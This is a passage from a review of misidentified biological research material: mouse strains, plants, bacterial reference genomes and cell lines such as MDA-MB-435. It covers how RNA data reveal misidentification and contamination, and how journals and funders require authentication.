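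The US repositories have started to issue a genetic quality report for each strain. Jennifer Brennan, who manages the centre at UNC, told UNC Health that the report is meant to start a conversation, not to assign blame. In November 2026, Magnuson and colleagues wrote that the network checks the background of incoming strains. They cite the survey, which five of them had co-authored, as evidence that background matters, but they do not mention that half the samples failed to match. Checks on incoming strains also don't cover those the network already holds, many of which it has kept for decades.

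### Why earlier counts were lower

Two earlier counts gave lower figures. The Jackson Laboratory's *Genetic contamination* estimates that as many as 10–15% of the strains it imports do not have the background that the donating researcher described. In one case, staff told an investigator that a strain she had received from a trusted colleague and used for over two years was not congenic. Her group then had to validate its earlier results and repeat experiments with a better control. Teboul and colleagues report a preliminary finding that about 40% of 230 lines at the UNC repository did not match their names. The usual faults were too little backcrossing, unexpected inbreeding and additional backgrounds. Unexpected constructs were infrequent.

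| Source | What was tested | What counted as a mismatch | Mismatch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Jackson Laboratory | Imported strains, hundreds a year | Background not as the donor described | Up to 10–15% |
| Teboul and colleagues | 230 lines at UNC | Any mismatch with the name | About 40% |
| Pardo-Manuel de Villena and colleagues | 611 repository samples | Any mismatch with the name | About 50% |
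| Pardo-Manuel de Villena and colleagues | 341 repository strains | Any unmet expectation | About 80% |

These figures do not show that mice match their names less often than they used to. The Jackson Laboratory counted only wrong backgrounds, while the UNC team also counted wrong constructs and strain types. The tests differ too. The Jackson Laboratory offers a custom panel of 150–200 markers, or about one for every 14–18 million letters of the genome, so a short stretch of donor DNA can fall between two markers. The laboratory, a nonprofit, sells these tests, but its estimate is the lowest of the four. The 40% and 50% figures come from the same group and probably include some of the same strains, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

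The 50% also can't be compared directly with error rates for cell lines, because an STR test checks only the donor, whereas a mouse fails if its name gives the wrong substrain. The closest equivalent to a misidentified cell line would be a mouse of an entirely different strain or one without its engineered mutation, and in the survey the mutation was usually present.

### Purchased mice, wild plants and reference bacteria

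Buying from a commercial breeder does not guarantee the right strain either. BALB/c is one of the most widely used inbred strains. In 1982, Kahan, Auerbach and colleagues reported in *Histocompatibility and isoenzyme differences in commercially supplied "BALB/c" mice* that mice sold under that name differed in their enzymes, the kind of marker Gartler had used on cell lines. They also differed in the tissue markers that determine whether a mouse accepts a graft. Mice of one inbred strain should accept each other's tissue, so these differences could ruin a transplant experiment. The following year, *Science* reported that a scientist was suing over genetically impure mice.

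Plant biologists have found errors of a different kind in *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small weed that they use much as other biologists use mice. Stock centres keep thousands of accessions, lines that each descend from a plant collected at a recorded place. *Source verification of mis-identified Arabidopsis thaliana accessions* (Anastasio, Platt and colleagues, 2011) examined 5,965 of them. Genetically identical plants usually grow near each other, so an accession that matched plants from far away was suspicious. The study flagged 286 accessions (4.8%) as possibly misidentified, though some of their recorded locations may be correct, because seeds occasionally travel a long way. A wrong location matters most to researchers who study how plants adapt to their local climate, and may not matter to someone who only needs a uniform line.

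In bacteria, the reference genome can be wrong. Each species has a type strain, a culture that defines the species name. To identify a new isolate, microbiologists often compare its genome with the type strain's and treat about 95% identity as the species boundary. Salvà-Serra and colleagues (2019) warn in *Beware of False "Type Strain" Genome Sequences* that some genomes in public databases carry a type strain's name but come from other bacteria. Anyone who uses such a genome may reject correctly labelled isolates and accept wrong ones, much as a vial of HeLa matches the public profile for WISH. Several culture collections usually keep the same type strain, so a laboratory can check fairly simply by ordering it from two of them, sequencing both and seeing whether either matches the database.

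## What published data and papers reveal about misidentified material

The surveys of cell banks and mouse repositories tested stocks that still existed. A reader who doubts a published result usually can't test the cells behind it, because they are long gone. An authentication certificate helps less than it seems to, because a laboratory might send one vial for STR profiling in March and run its experiment on another in September. The certificate could then be accurate even if the experiment used the wrong cells. Some experiments, though, leave a record of whose cells were used.

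### Identifying cells from RNA data

RNA sequencing (RNA-seq) measures which genes cells are using. A machine reads millions of short fragments of the cells' RNA, and software counts how many came from each gene. Cells copy RNA from their DNA, so these fragments, called reads, also carry the donor's single-letter variants. Most journals require authors to put the reads in a public database, where anyone can check them years later.

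Müller, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *RNA-seq-derived sequence variations are excellent features for cell line identification*, tested this method on 90 samples of 22 human cell lines, which different people had prepared and different facilities had sequenced between 2017 and 2024. For each sample, they listed the positions where the reads differed from the reference human genome, ignoring variants that occurred in only one sample. They then calculated the share of variants that each pair of samples had in common, and grouped the most similar samples. Each of the 22 resulting clusters contained all the samples of one line and no others. The method still worked with 500,000 reads per sample, while a typical experiment has more than ten million.

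Grouping the same samples by gene activity did not work. Samples of the pancreatic cancer line PANC-1, for example, fell into very different clusters. Gene activity changes with growth conditions, but the donor's genetic variants mostly stay the same.

The team identified unknown samples by comparing their variants with those on record for 1,771 cell lines. Their program ranks the lines by the percentage of each line's recorded variants that appear in the sample. The top match was the right line for 69 of 79 test samples and a line from the same donor for the other ten. All the MCF-7 samples, for example, matched best with KPL-1, which is derived from MCF-7. Even when the match was correct, the sample contained only 9–48% of the line's recorded variants, presumably in large part because variants in genes that the cells aren't using don't appear in RNA.

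The method is less sensitive to mixtures than STR profiling. In mixtures of two pancreatic cancer lines, SW1990 and Panc-03.27, the program reliably identified the minority line when it made up 25% of the cells but not when it made up 10%. STR profiles showed extra alleles in every mixture, but all the mixtures would have passed on match score alone, as the contaminated CHP-212 culture did. Even when half the cells were SW1990, the score against Panc-03.27 was 89%.

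The check's main advantage is that it tests the cells that produced the data. It also costs nothing extra once someone has sequenced them. But it covers only those cells, and the drug tests and microscope images in the same paper may have used cells from other flasks.

### Mycoplasma in public RNA data

Reads that don't match the expected species can also reveal contamination. After a mycoplasma outbreak in their laboratory, Olarerin-George and Hogenesch (2015), in *Assessing the prevalence of mycoplasma contamination in cell culture*, looked for mycoplasma in other labs' published data. They downloaded the first million reads from each of 9,395 human, other primate and rodent samples, which belonged to 884 series (a series is roughly one project). They searched for reads that matched any of four mycoplasma genomes and discarded those that matched another organism equally well or better.

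A series counted as contaminated if at least one sample had 100 or more mycoplasma reads per million. Of the 484 series with cultured cells, 52 (11%) were contaminated, compared with none of the 344 series without them. The paper's abstract mistakenly applies the 11% to all 884 series. This is wrong because tissue taken straight from an animal was never likely to have mycoplasma. The uncultured series are still useful as a control. Some bacterial reads are normal in this kind of data. *A systematic sequencing-based approach for microbial contaminant detection and functional inference*, a survey of 389 public datasets, found possible microbial reads in amounts from 0.15% to 18.7%. It is therefore reassuring that no uncultured series reached the mycoplasma threshold.

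The true rate is probably higher than 11%. About 90% of the mycoplasma reads came from ribosomal RNA, which many laboratories try to remove before sequencing, and thorough removal would hide an infection. Lowering the threshold to ten reads per million raises the rate to about 15%.

It is less clear how much the infections changed the results. In seven infected cells from one lymphoma line, the activity of 61 human genes rose or fell with the number of mycoplasma reads. But when Olarerin-George and Hogenesch shuffled the data at random, they still got 19 such genes on average. Seven cells from one experiment are weak evidence, and Dayanidhi and colleagues' comparison of infected and clean organoids is more convincing. Some infections were so heavy that it would be surprising if they had no effect. In the worst series, mycoplasma supplied 14% of the reads in at least one sample. Of the 20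 most contaminated series, 18 had led to publications, including papers in *Nature* and *Cell*, and two of those papers had more than 500 citations.

### HeLa in The Cancer Genome Atlas

The Cancer Genome Atlas is a large public collection of data from patients' tumours, so it should contain no cell lines. The HeLa cell line carries part of a virus, human papillomavirus 18 (HPV18), in its DNA. Cantalupo and colleagues found HPV18 in some of the atlas's tumours that were not cervical cancers, and showed that the viral DNA had 23 variants specific to HeLa.

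In *Virus expression detection reveals RNA-sequencing contamination in TCGA*, Selitsky, Marron and colleagues (2020) looked for the source of HPV18 reads in data from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA). They found HPV18 in 233 of 9,143 samples sequenced at one centre, and 131 of the 233 were not cervical cancers. Those 131 had a median of four HPV18 reads each, compared with an average of about 14,300 in the cervical cancers. Seventeen of the 131 had reads covering some of the 23 variant sites used for comparison with the HeLa cell line, and all 17 matched HeLa.

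A second virus helped the team identify the probable source. They found reads from a mouse virus, XMV43, in 96 samples, often the same ones that contained HPV18. The sequencing centre had regularly run a control that contained both viruses. It was made of RNA from a pool of cell lines, plus RNA from the centre's own MCF-7 cells. The centre's MCF-7 stock was infected with the mouse virus, while data from two other laboratories' MCF-7 cells showed no trace of it. So the contamination probably came from the control, although the team never worked out how. The contamination peaked in 2011, the year after the centre sequenced most of the control.

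These tumours were correctly labelled and contained only a trace of something else. Four stray reads among tens of millions will not noticeably change a measurement of gene activity, but they could badly mislead someone searching the atlas for viruses that cause kidney or lung cancer. The same 23 variants can also reveal that one cell line has completely replaced another. *Characterization of a new case of XMLV (Bxv1) contamination* used them to confirm that a line sold as Hep2 (clone 2B) was HeLa.

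### Samples from the wrong person

Gene activity can also show whether a sample came from a man or a woman. In *Whose sample is it anyway?*, Toker, Feng and colleagues (2016) checked the recorded sex of 4,160 samples in 70 human datasets against the activity of three genes: XIST, which is active in cells with two X chromosomes, and KDM5D and RPS4Y1, which are on the Y chromosome. The recorded sex did not match the gene activity in 83 samples (2%) across 32 datasets (46%).

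Only 2% of samples were wrong, but 46% of datasets contained at least one error, mostly because each dataset had many samples, about 59 on average. If every dataset had 59 samples and 2% of samples were wrong at random, about 70% of datasets (1 − 0.98⁵⁹) would contain an error. The real figure is lower because the datasets vary in size and errors tend to occur together.

Some of the mismatches might only be errors in recording a person's sex. To check, the team looked at four studies in which different laboratories had analysed brain tissue from the same group of people. An error in the shared records would have appeared in all four. Instead, one study had one mismatch and another had five, all for different people, and those people's data matched their recorded sex in the other studies. The samples or their data had evidently been mixed up.

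This test cannot detect a swap between two women's samples. Grinberg (2015), in *Highlight report*, points out that about half of all mix-ups will go unnoticed in a dataset with equal numbers of men and women, so the true rate could be nearer 4% of samples. Grinberg was summarising an analysis by Lohr and colleagues, who found annotation errors in 40% of 45 datasets.

Later work has given similar results. *Large-scale labeling and assessment of sex bias in publicly available expression data* extends the test to many more human studies and estimates that 2% of samples and 52% of studies are affected. *reGenotyper* instead compares gene activity with each animal's recorded genotype, and flagged four of 208 worm lines and two of 96 mouse lines, again about 2%. *RNA2HLA*, which compares immune-system genes between samples that should come from the same person, found mislabelled samples in two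 of the four studies its developers tried it on.

Toker and colleagues note that one wrong sample in 59 rarely changes a study's conclusion. A misidentified cell line is more serious because every sample in the experiment is wrong in the same way, so none stands out from the others.

### Counting papers that used false lines

Most papers have no sequencing data to check. Horbach and Halffman (2017), in *The ghosts of HeLa*, therefore searched for the names of cell lines that were already known to be false. They started with the 451 lines that ICLAC's register then listed as having no known authentic stock, and used two methods:

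- For 255 of the lines they found the paper that first described the line, and collected every paper that cited it.
- For all 451 they searched titles, abstracts and keywords for the line's name together with a word such as "cells", in the 25 research fields where such papers were most common.

Together these searches found 32,755 papers. The two researchers read random samples and found that 6.5% were false hits, which would leave about 30,600 papers. Some false hits were papers that used a line on the register but described it correctly, for example by calling KB cells HeLa.

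The count is probably still too low. Many authors name their cell lines only in the methods section, which the search did not cover. Horbach and Halffman also searched for only one spelling of each name, and had to restrict or drop names with other meanings, such as WISH. The ICLAC register has since grown by more than a hundred misidentified lines, so the same search today would find more papers even among those published before the original search.

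By the study's estimate, there were 4.5–5 million research papers on cells, so about 0.7% of them involved false lines. That is far below the error rates in surveys of cell stocks, because the search covered only false lines listed in the register. Over 36% of the affected papers came from the United States, mainly because it publishes so much.

The analysis counted half a million citations to the affected papers. The paper's abstract describes these as half a million citing papers, but one paper can cite several of the affected ones. The paper also reports that the number of affected papers was still growing, which shows that decades of warnings had not stopped researchers from using false lines. It does not show that they were using them more often, because biomedical publishing as a whole was growing too.

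### When a false line leads to a false conclusion

Horbach and Halffman do not claim that all 32,755 papers are wrong, and they did not estimate how many are. They did look closely at three cases, which they picked at random from the register:

| Cell line | Described as | Actually | Papers found | Published after the error was known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALVA-31 | Prostate cancer | PC-3, another prostate cancer line | 56 | 22 |
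| Four thymic lines | Thymus | Liver cancer | 69 | 43 |
| JCA-1 | Prostate cancer | Bladder cancer | 64 | 18 |

A simple way to test such a paper is to substitute the cells' true identity into its main claim and see whether the claim still makes sense. A finding about how ALVA-31 responds to a hormone still applies to prostate cancer cells, but liver cancer cells can't support a finding about the thymus. The result of the test also depends on the experiment. One group repeated its ALVA-31 work in PC-3 to check that the effect was not specific to one kind of cell. The original result may well be right, but because ALVA-31 and PC-3 are the same line, the replication was no evidence that the effect occurs in other cells.

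The damage is greatest when a whole field relies on misidentified cell lines. *Genetic Profiling Reveals Cross-Contamination and Misidentification* examined six widely used lines for adenoid cystic carcinoma, a rare cancer that usually starts in the salivary glands. Three were HeLa, one was the bladder cancer line T24, one was from a mouse and one was from a rat, so agreement between studies of these cells is not evidence about the disease.

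At the other extreme, the misidentified lines may hardly matter. PLOS ONE's *Expression of Concern* (2020) covers a study of cancer of the nasopharynx (the upper throat) in which four of the eight cell lines in one experiment were possibly contaminated or misidentified. The study used other lines to work out what the gene it investigated does, so that part of the argument was unaffected. Gartler noted in 1968 that HeLa is as good as any other line for experiments that need only a human cell that grows.

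### MDA-MB-435: breast cancer or melanoma?

On 23 January 1976, researchers at the MD Anderson hospital in Texas began culturing the cell line MDA-MB-435, which they reported came from a 31-year-old woman with breast cancer. Its cells spread unusually well in mice, so it became the most popular model of metastatic breast cancer. More than 650 studies had used it by the time Scudellari's news feature *A case of mistaken identity* appeared in *The Scientist*.

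Doubts about MDA-MB-435 began in 2000, when a comparison of gene activity in 60 cancer lines grouped it with the melanomas. Researchers at AstraZeneca then found that none of the breast genes they tested were active in the line, but several genes typical of pigment cells were. By 2006, other groups had compared its DNA with that of other lines and shown that it came from the same person as the melanoma line M14.

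That left open which of the two labels was wrong. Defenders of MDA-MB-435 pointed out that it could make breast-specific proteins and milk lipids. Its melanoma markers did not rule out breast cancer, since 18% of breast cancers have them, according to *Are MDA-MB435 cells mammary carcinoma cells or melanoma cells?* (Pfeffer, 2011). Chambers also made a good genetic argument in a 2009 letter. M14 supposedly came from a man, but both lines had two X chromosomes, so perhaps M14 was mislabeled and both lines came from the woman with breast cancer.

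Korch, Hall and colleagues (2017), in *Authentication of M14 melanoma cell line proves misidentification of MDA‐MB‐435*, settled the question with old material from the institute that kept the M14 donor's samples. They obtained M14 cells frozen on 2 December 1975, seven weeks before MDA-MB-435 existed. They also obtained serum taken from the melanoma patient in December 1973, and a line called ML14 that the originators had grown from his white blood cells. Part of the result was:

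| DNA site | Patient's serum | ML14 | M14 | MDA-MB-435S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amelogenin | X, Y | X, Y | X | X |
| D2S1338 | 19, 24 | 19, 24 | 19, 24 | 19, 24 |
| D3S1358 | 14, 16 | 14, 16 | 14, 16 | 14 |
| D7S820 | 8, 10 | 8, 10 | 8, 10 | 8 |
| D8S1179 | 13, 14 | 13, 14 | 13 | 13, 14 |
| FGA | 21, 26 | 21, 25, 26 | 21 | 21 |

MDA-MB-435S is a variant of MDA-MB-435 that its originator deposited in 1982. Over all 16 sites, M14 matched the serum at 93% and MDA-MB-435S at 85%. The difference comes almost entirely from alleles that MDA-MB-435S has lost, as expected of a line that has been in culture longer. But at D8S1179 it has kept an allele that the 1975 vials of M14 lack, so it presumably descends from a different branch of the M14 culture.

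The serum is the best evidence because nobody had cultured it, so other cells could not have contaminated it in culture. It shows that M14 came from the melanoma patient and that he was a man. M14's second X chromosome is almost certainly a copy of the first, because the team found only one version at all seven sites they tested on the X. A woman's two X chromosomes would normally differ at one or more of those sites. Most of the Y had disappeared, but a piece of it was attached to chromosome 22 in both M14 and MDA-MB-435S.

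The protein evidence was never strong enough to outweigh this. Cancer cells often switch on genes from other tissues, and both breast cancer and melanoma do this. *Density-dependent lineage instability of MDA-MB-435 breast cancer cells*, which defends the breast cancer identity, reports that the melanoma marker melan A roughly doubled when the cells were crowded, but was still less than a tenth of the level in an ordinary melanoma line. However, M14 came from an unpigmented tumour, so weak melanoma markers are expected.

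Nobody knows exactly when the switch happened. The scientists who established the two lines published a paper together, accepted in 1979, so each laboratory may have had the other's cells. According to the deposit record for MDA-MB-435S, the culture resembled the original tumour until a faster-growing, spindle-shaped cell emerged. In retrospect, these were probably M14 cells outgrowing the original ones.

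Korch and colleagues found that 123 of 221 papers from 2013–2016 (56%) still called MDA-MB-435 a breast line, years after the DNA comparisons. One reason researchers kept the old description was the number of papers that used it. Alison Allan, a cancer researcher in Ontario, told Scudellari that 500 papers said breast and five said melanoma. Those counts are a poor guide to the line's identity, because the 500 relied on the label and only the five had tested it. Selvarangan Ponnazhagan, a pathologist in Alabama, said he was not very interested in what the line was, because it damaged bone in the way he wanted to study. That is a reasonable basis for using the line to study bone damage, but it doesn't justify presenting the results as findings about breast cancer.

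James Rae of the University of Michigan, who did much of the work exposing MDA-MB-435 as melanoma, suggested rereading the old studies as melanoma research. This should work for measurements of the cells themselves. It works less well for a study that compared the line with milder breast cancer lines to find out what makes breast cancer spread, since some of the differences would be those between melanoma and breast cancer. Researchers can also avoid the problem by disclosing it. *Histone deacetylase activity mediates acquired resistance towards structurally diverse HSP90 inhibitors* describes the dispute and uses the line as a general model of advanced cancer. Its conclusions about drug resistance don't obviously depend on the tissue.

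### Cell lines that may not exist

Jennifer Byrne of the University of Sydney and her colleagues found cell line names that, unlike M14 and HeLa, may not refer to real cells. The discovery began with a student project on a small group of papers about one human gene, as Byrne recounts in Retraction Watch's *Misspelled cell lines take on new lives*. Some of the names looked like misspellings of contaminated lines.

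Oste, Pathmendra and colleagues (2024), in *Misspellings or "miscellings"*, collected 23 names that did not match any indexed human cell line, and studied 420 papers that mentioned one or more of eight of them. Seven of the names appeared as separate cell lines in 235 of the papers (56%). These names include BGC-803 and MGC-823, which look like blends of BGC-823 and MGC-803, two supposed stomach cancer lines that are contaminated with HeLa.

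A typing error could easily produce the name BGC-803, but it would not easily explain the team's other findings. Nobody seems to have published a description of how any of the seven lines was established. Authors said they had obtained six of them from repositories with public catalogues, but the catalogues did not list them. Some papers stated that three of the lines had STR profiles, but the team could not find those profiles.

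Byrne told *Science*, in *Hundreds of cancer papers mention cell lines that don't seem to exist*, that this looked like a "massive invention of data and experiments that probably never happened". Paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated manuscripts, could spread a misspelling by reusing the same text. The published study is more cautious and calls for further investigation. For some of the papers, someone may have mislabelled a real flask of BGC-823 by mistake and passed it on under the new name. Those experiments would then have happened, probably on HeLa cells. Fabrication seems more likely where a paper also names a supplier that never had the line, but showing it for any one paper would require the authors' records or cells.

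### How journals correct affected papers

Horbach and Halffman write that journals rarely correct or retract papers that used a false line. Ralston and Haskayne add that when authors do respond, they more often mention the problem in a new publication, which may not be clearly linked to the old one. Someone who finds the original paper therefore has no warning that the line was false.

When journals do retract a paper, a false cell line may be only one of several problems. The *Retraction Note* (2026) for a stomach cancer paper by Wei, Li and colleagues begins with suspicious images and contradictory results, then adds that three of the lines were contaminated with HeLa. PLOS ONE's *Retraction* (2025) of another stomach cancer paper also started with concerns about images, and the editors noticed the contaminated line, SGC-7901, while investigating them. By contrast, the researchers who retracted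 their papers over the wrong mice and mislabelled bacteria had found an error in their own material.

*Nasopharyngeal Carcinoma Cell Lines*, a review, describes a January 2024 search for papers that used eight of these lines known to be contaminated with HeLa. Both the number of papers and the citations to them had kept increasing after the contamination was announced. A few months later, Makowska, Kontny and Weiskirchen (2024) wrote to a journal, in *HeLa cells cross-contaminated nasopharyngeal carcinoma cell lines*, about a new study that used seven supposedly authenticated lines.

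Horbach and Halffman argue against retracting all such papers. Nearly all the errors were honest, some researchers have more than a hundred affected papers, and much of the data is still usable if readers know which cells produced it. They propose a short notice beside each paper giving the line's true identity and a reference, so that readers can judge the rest themselves. This seems right for most cases, including ALVA-31 and much of the work on MDA-MB-435. Someone would have to check each of the 32,755 papers in the search results before attaching a notice, because otherwise roughly one notice in fifteen would be wrong.

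## Authentication requirements of journals and funders

Correcting published papers one at a time is slow, and other researchers have already used the papers by the time a correction appears. Funders and journals can ask about the cells before they pay for a study or publish it. Some ask for a testing plan, some for a statement that the authors tested their cells, and a few for the test report itself.

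### What NIH asks for

In 2007 Roland Nardone and other cell biologists wrote an open letter to Michael Leavitt, then the US health secretary, asking that NIH act on false cell lines. On 28 November NIH published a notice urging researchers to be diligent and reviewers to be more careful, but applicants still did not have to submit anything.

This changed for most research grants with applications due from 25 January 2016. NIH (2015) told applicants to attach a brief description of how they would ensure the identity and validity of their "key" resources. A resource is key if it is integral to the research, could influence the data, and may differ between laboratories or over time. Examples include cell lines and antibodies, but not standard buffers. Applicants who use no key resources must still attach a short statement saying so, according to Legacy Health's *Authentication Plan*.

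Indiana CTSI's *Guidance for Reviewers Rigor and Transparency SRF* (2025) limits the plan to about a page, says that it should not include authentication data, and has reviewers discuss it only after they have settled their final scores. Souren and colleagues overstate the rule when they list NIH among the funders that require proof of authentication with an application.

NIH kept this arrangement when it reorganised its peer review in January 2025. Under its *Simplified Peer Review Framework*, last updated in April 2026, reviewers evaluate the plan but must not let it affect the overall score. Applicants must answer any questions from reviewers before they get the money, so the rule has some force. But a laboratory could write an excellent plan and never run the test. NIH expects annual progress reports to discuss rigour in general, but its 2015 notice does not require DNA profiles.

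### What journals ask for

Journals can ask for authentication results because the experiments are finished by the time they receive a manuscript. *The need for a worldwide consensus for cell line authentication* (Fusenig, Capes-Davis and colleagues, 2017) lists 17 journals and publishers with a policy on authentication, of which ten required it and seven only encouraged it.

It is hard to tell which journals require authentication and which only encourage it. Fusenig and colleagues list the *Nature* journals under "required", but *Genetic Insights into the Economic Toll of Cell Line Misidentification* (2026) says that they "strongly encourage" authentication and may delay acceptance until they receive certificates. The same review says that authors submitting to the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) upload a certificate, which software then checks. But an expert quoted in Biocompare's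 *Authenticate Combating Misidentified and Contaminated Cell Lines* complains that AACR journals let authors simply declare that they did not authenticate their cells. The policies may have changed between these accounts, or the submission form may have both a space for a certificate and a box for authors who don't have one.

*The Rigor and Transparency Index Quality Metric* found that, among 2019 papers that used cell lines, 71% in *eLife* and 54% in *Oncogene* mentioned authentication or a test for contamination. These rates were among the highest of any journal. A mycoplasma test alone counted, so the share of papers reporting an identity test may have been much lower.

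Research institutions and drug regulators have rules too. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas requires its researchers to authenticate their cell lines every year, which could catch a mistake before they base a paper on it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends genetic tests, such as STR profiling, on the cell banks used to make experimental gene therapies.

| Organisation | What it asks for | When | Who checks |
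|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | A plan, without data | With the grant application | Reviewers, who do not score it |
| *Nature* journals | Authentication, with certificates on request | Before acceptance | Editors |
| *International Journal of Cancer* | A test report or a recent invoice from a trusted supplier | Before peer review | A qualified member of the editorial team |
| MD Anderson | A test of each line | Every year | The institution |
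| FDA, for gene therapies | Genetic tests of the cell bank (recommended) | Before trials in people | The regulator |

Technical standards describe how to test but don't require anyone to do it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a specification on cell line authentication, ISO/TS 23511, in 2023. ISO does not inspect laboratories, so the specification is binding only where a funder, customer or regulator requires it. A separate standard, ISO 17025, covers the competence of testing laboratories, which must run controls with every batch and take part in outside proficiency tests to be accredited. This makes their reports more trustworthy, but it can't ensure that the customer sent the vial used in the experiment.

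Laboratories can also be slow to adopt a good standard. NIST, the US standards institute, reported that they had not widely adopted the one for human cell lines four years after it appeared.

### The International Journal of Cancer's mandate

The *International Journal of Cancer* (IJC) made the best-documented attempt to enforce authentication. In October 2007 its editors proposed that leading journals adopt a joint requirement, and in 2009 they approached some funders. The few funders that replied acknowledged the problem but said it was the responsibility of reviewers and scientists. The IJC went ahead alone. It recommended authentication in 2010, required it from 2011, and enforced the requirement more strictly from 2012.

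Authors had to show one of three things for each human cell line:

- they had bought it from a reliable source within the past four years
- a cell bank or testing company had profiled it within the past four years, with a match of at least 80%
- they had profiled it themselves within that time, and supplied the data and a signed form saying that they had checked it against the standard database

If the documents were missing or invalid, the journal returned the manuscript and paused its review. It returned about 13% of all submissions for this reason in 2011 and 17–18% in 2012 and 2013. Some authors argued that the cells were a gift from another laboratory or had already appeared in several papers. Others offered to test their cells only if the journal promised to accept the paper. Many declared that they had used no cell lines when they had, so staff had to check every manuscript.

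Over the three years, authors resubmitted 71% of the returned papers from Europe, 64% of those from North America and 49% of those from Asia. The journal accepted resubmitted papers slightly more often than submissions in general, and Fusenig and colleagues conclude that it lost no papers worth publishing. This doesn't follow, because nobody knows how the papers that never came back would have fared. The editors also saw no measurable fall in submissions, which is a stronger reassurance.

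The paperwork took about 240 extra hours over three years, or roughly two working weeks a year, plus the time editors spent judging the documents. That seems like a small amount of work for a journal of this size.

### What the journal found in 2018–2021

Souren and colleagues examined a later period, from July 2018 to June 2021, in which the journal considered for peer review 747 manuscripts with original data on human cell lines. The journal had to return about 65% of them at first because the documents were not valid. The earlier percentages also counted papers without cell lines, so this figure does not show that compliance had fallen sharply since 2013.

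The 747 manuscripts used 4,138 cell lines, of which 216 (5.2%) were misidentified. The true number is probably higher, because the journal never got valid documents for about a quarter of the lines. Among the misidentified lines, 126 were already on record as false lines with no known authentic stock. Any journal could catch these by looking up the names in Cellosaurus, without requiring a test. Most of the others would have been found only through authentication.

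The journal rejected 35 manuscripts (4.7%) for severe cell line problems. Six of these came with clearly falsified documents, such as altered DNA traces or fake invoices. In many less serious cases, the authors had to remove or rename one cell line, so the check also improved papers.

Some false lines still passed the journal's checks. The journal had accepted invoices from commercial suppliers, but several Chinese cell banks and companies were selling HeLa under other names, sometimes with misleading certificates. A supposed lung cancer line called SPC-A1 had a profile that matched nothing in the databases. When staff searched again two years later, it matched a liver cancer line whose profile had become available.

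The journal now accepts only documents no more than three years old and asks for the original DNA traces. It advises authors not to publish those traces, because paper mills could copy them. Authors who establish a new cell line can still publish the list of alleles, which other laboratories need for comparison.

### Did the mandate work?

Ralston and Haskayne cite about 1,400 manuscripts that authors did not resubmit in 2011–2013 and 216 misidentified lines in 2019–2022, and call this "indicative of improvement". The figure of 216 is correct, but it covers July 2018 to June 2021. The text of the paper by Fusenig and colleagues gives percentages, not the 1,400 figure.

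The 1,400 is more likely the number of manuscripts the journal returned than the number never resubmitted. At the reported rates of return, 1,400 returned manuscripts would mean about 2,900 submissions a year. That fits the paper's report that Asia supplied most of the returned manuscripts in 2012, when the journal sent back just over 20% of about 1,200 Asian submissions. If 1,400 had never been resubmitted, the journal would have received around 6,000 or more submissions a year, too many for Asia to have supplied most of the returned ones. A better estimate of the number never resubmitted is about 600.

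The two figures cannot show improvement because the first counts manuscripts with inadequate documentation, many of which may have used good cells, while the second counts false cell lines.

Nobody measured the share of false lines in manuscripts from before 2011, so a real before-and-after comparison isn't possible. The closest substitute is a search of titles and abstracts for HBL-100, a known false line. Fusenig and colleagues found two IJC papers from January 2010 to January 2016 that mentioned it, both submitted before the mandate, while its use in other journals kept rising. The comparison with other journals helps, but two papers are very few, and the search would miss papers that named the line only in their methods sections.

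Even with better data, the effect of the rule would be hard to separate from other changes. Testing became easier, databases grew, and the mix of authors may have shifted. More false lines also became known, which makes later manuscripts look worse even if laboratories are more careful. *Genetic Insights into the Economic Toll of Cell Line Misidentification* suggests a stepped-wedge study, in which institutions start mandatory testing at different times and those still waiting serve as controls.

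The most serious difficulty is that authors can submit to another journal. Souren and colleagues followed up 63 manuscripts that the IJC had turned away with serious cell line problems. The IJC had told the authors what was wrong, but other journals published 50 of the manuscripts, and 45 of those still contained the data from the misidentified lines. In five cases the authors had given a known false line a different name. The IJC's mandate therefore kept the false data out of print, at least for a while, in only 18 of the 63 cases. According to ICLAC's *Institutional Best Lab Practices Cell Line Authentication* (2023), most journal and funder requirements are not very stringent, which makes it easy for authors to find another journal.

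### Why mycoplasma rules came sooner

Biologists first reported mycoplasma in cell cultures in 1956. Within a few years the US Public Health Service required a test for it in cultures used to make viral vaccines, and about a decade later the FDA put mycoplasma testing into federal regulations. *The history, landscape, and outlook of human cell line authentication and security* (Harbut, Makris and colleagues) says that this early action greatly reduced contamination, and contrasts it with the slow response to misidentification.

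The contrast is fair for vaccine manufacturers but less so for research laboratories. A manufacturer that fails the test can't sell its vaccine, but a university laboratory faces no such penalty. Olarerin-George and Hogenesch found mycoplasma in 11% of the cell culture projects they checked, half a century after the vaccine rule. The IJC required identity tests several years before it required mycoplasma tests. Whether someone had the power to stop the work probably mattered more than the kind of contamination.

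The delay was also partly due to limited technology. In the early 1960s, laboratories could test for mycoplasma but had no general way to tell one person's cells from another's. That excuse weakened with the enzyme tests of the 1970s and disappeared once DNA profiling became routine.

Embarrassment also played a part, and scientists who were willing to admit a mistake evidently could not always get it into print. Harbut and colleagues recount that Jonas Salk, the developer of the polio vaccine, once injected cancer patients with HeLa cells that he believed were monkey heart cells. He described this at a conference in 1978, but the editors left his remarks out of the published proceedings. A year later, a reviewer asked two other scientists to remove details of suspected contamination from their manuscript.

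Many laboratory heads also think that contamination is a problem only in other laboratories. Gertrude Buehring's 2004 survey of 483 researchers found that fewer than half regularly verified their cell lines, and that 9% were using known HeLa contaminants. Cost is a weaker explanation for the lack of testing in well-funded laboratories, since a commercial test costs about $100–200, but Fusenig and colleagues report that it was an obstacle for some authors in developing countries.

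### Does testing return 3,200%?

Ralston and Haskayne, who work for testing companies, repeat an estimate that authentication returns over 3,200% on its cost in five years. It comes from *Genetic Insights into the Economic Toll of Cell Line Misidentification*, which obtained it with a single prompt to OpenAI's o3 model. The main assumptions are:

- the laboratory tests every line twice a year, at €150 a test and with no cost for staff time
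- without testing, each line has a 10% chance of being misidentified each year
- each misidentified line costs €100,000
- testing prevents all of that loss

For each line, the laboratory spends €300 a year and avoids an expected loss of 0.10 × €100,000 = €10,000. The return is (10,000 − 300) / 300, or 3,233%. The number of lines and the number of years cancel out, so the result depends entirely on the assumptions above. Changing just two of them has a large effect:

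| Yearly risk per line | Loss per false line | Return on testing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | €100,000 | 3,233% |
| 2% | €100,000 | 567% |
| 2% | €20,000 | 33% |
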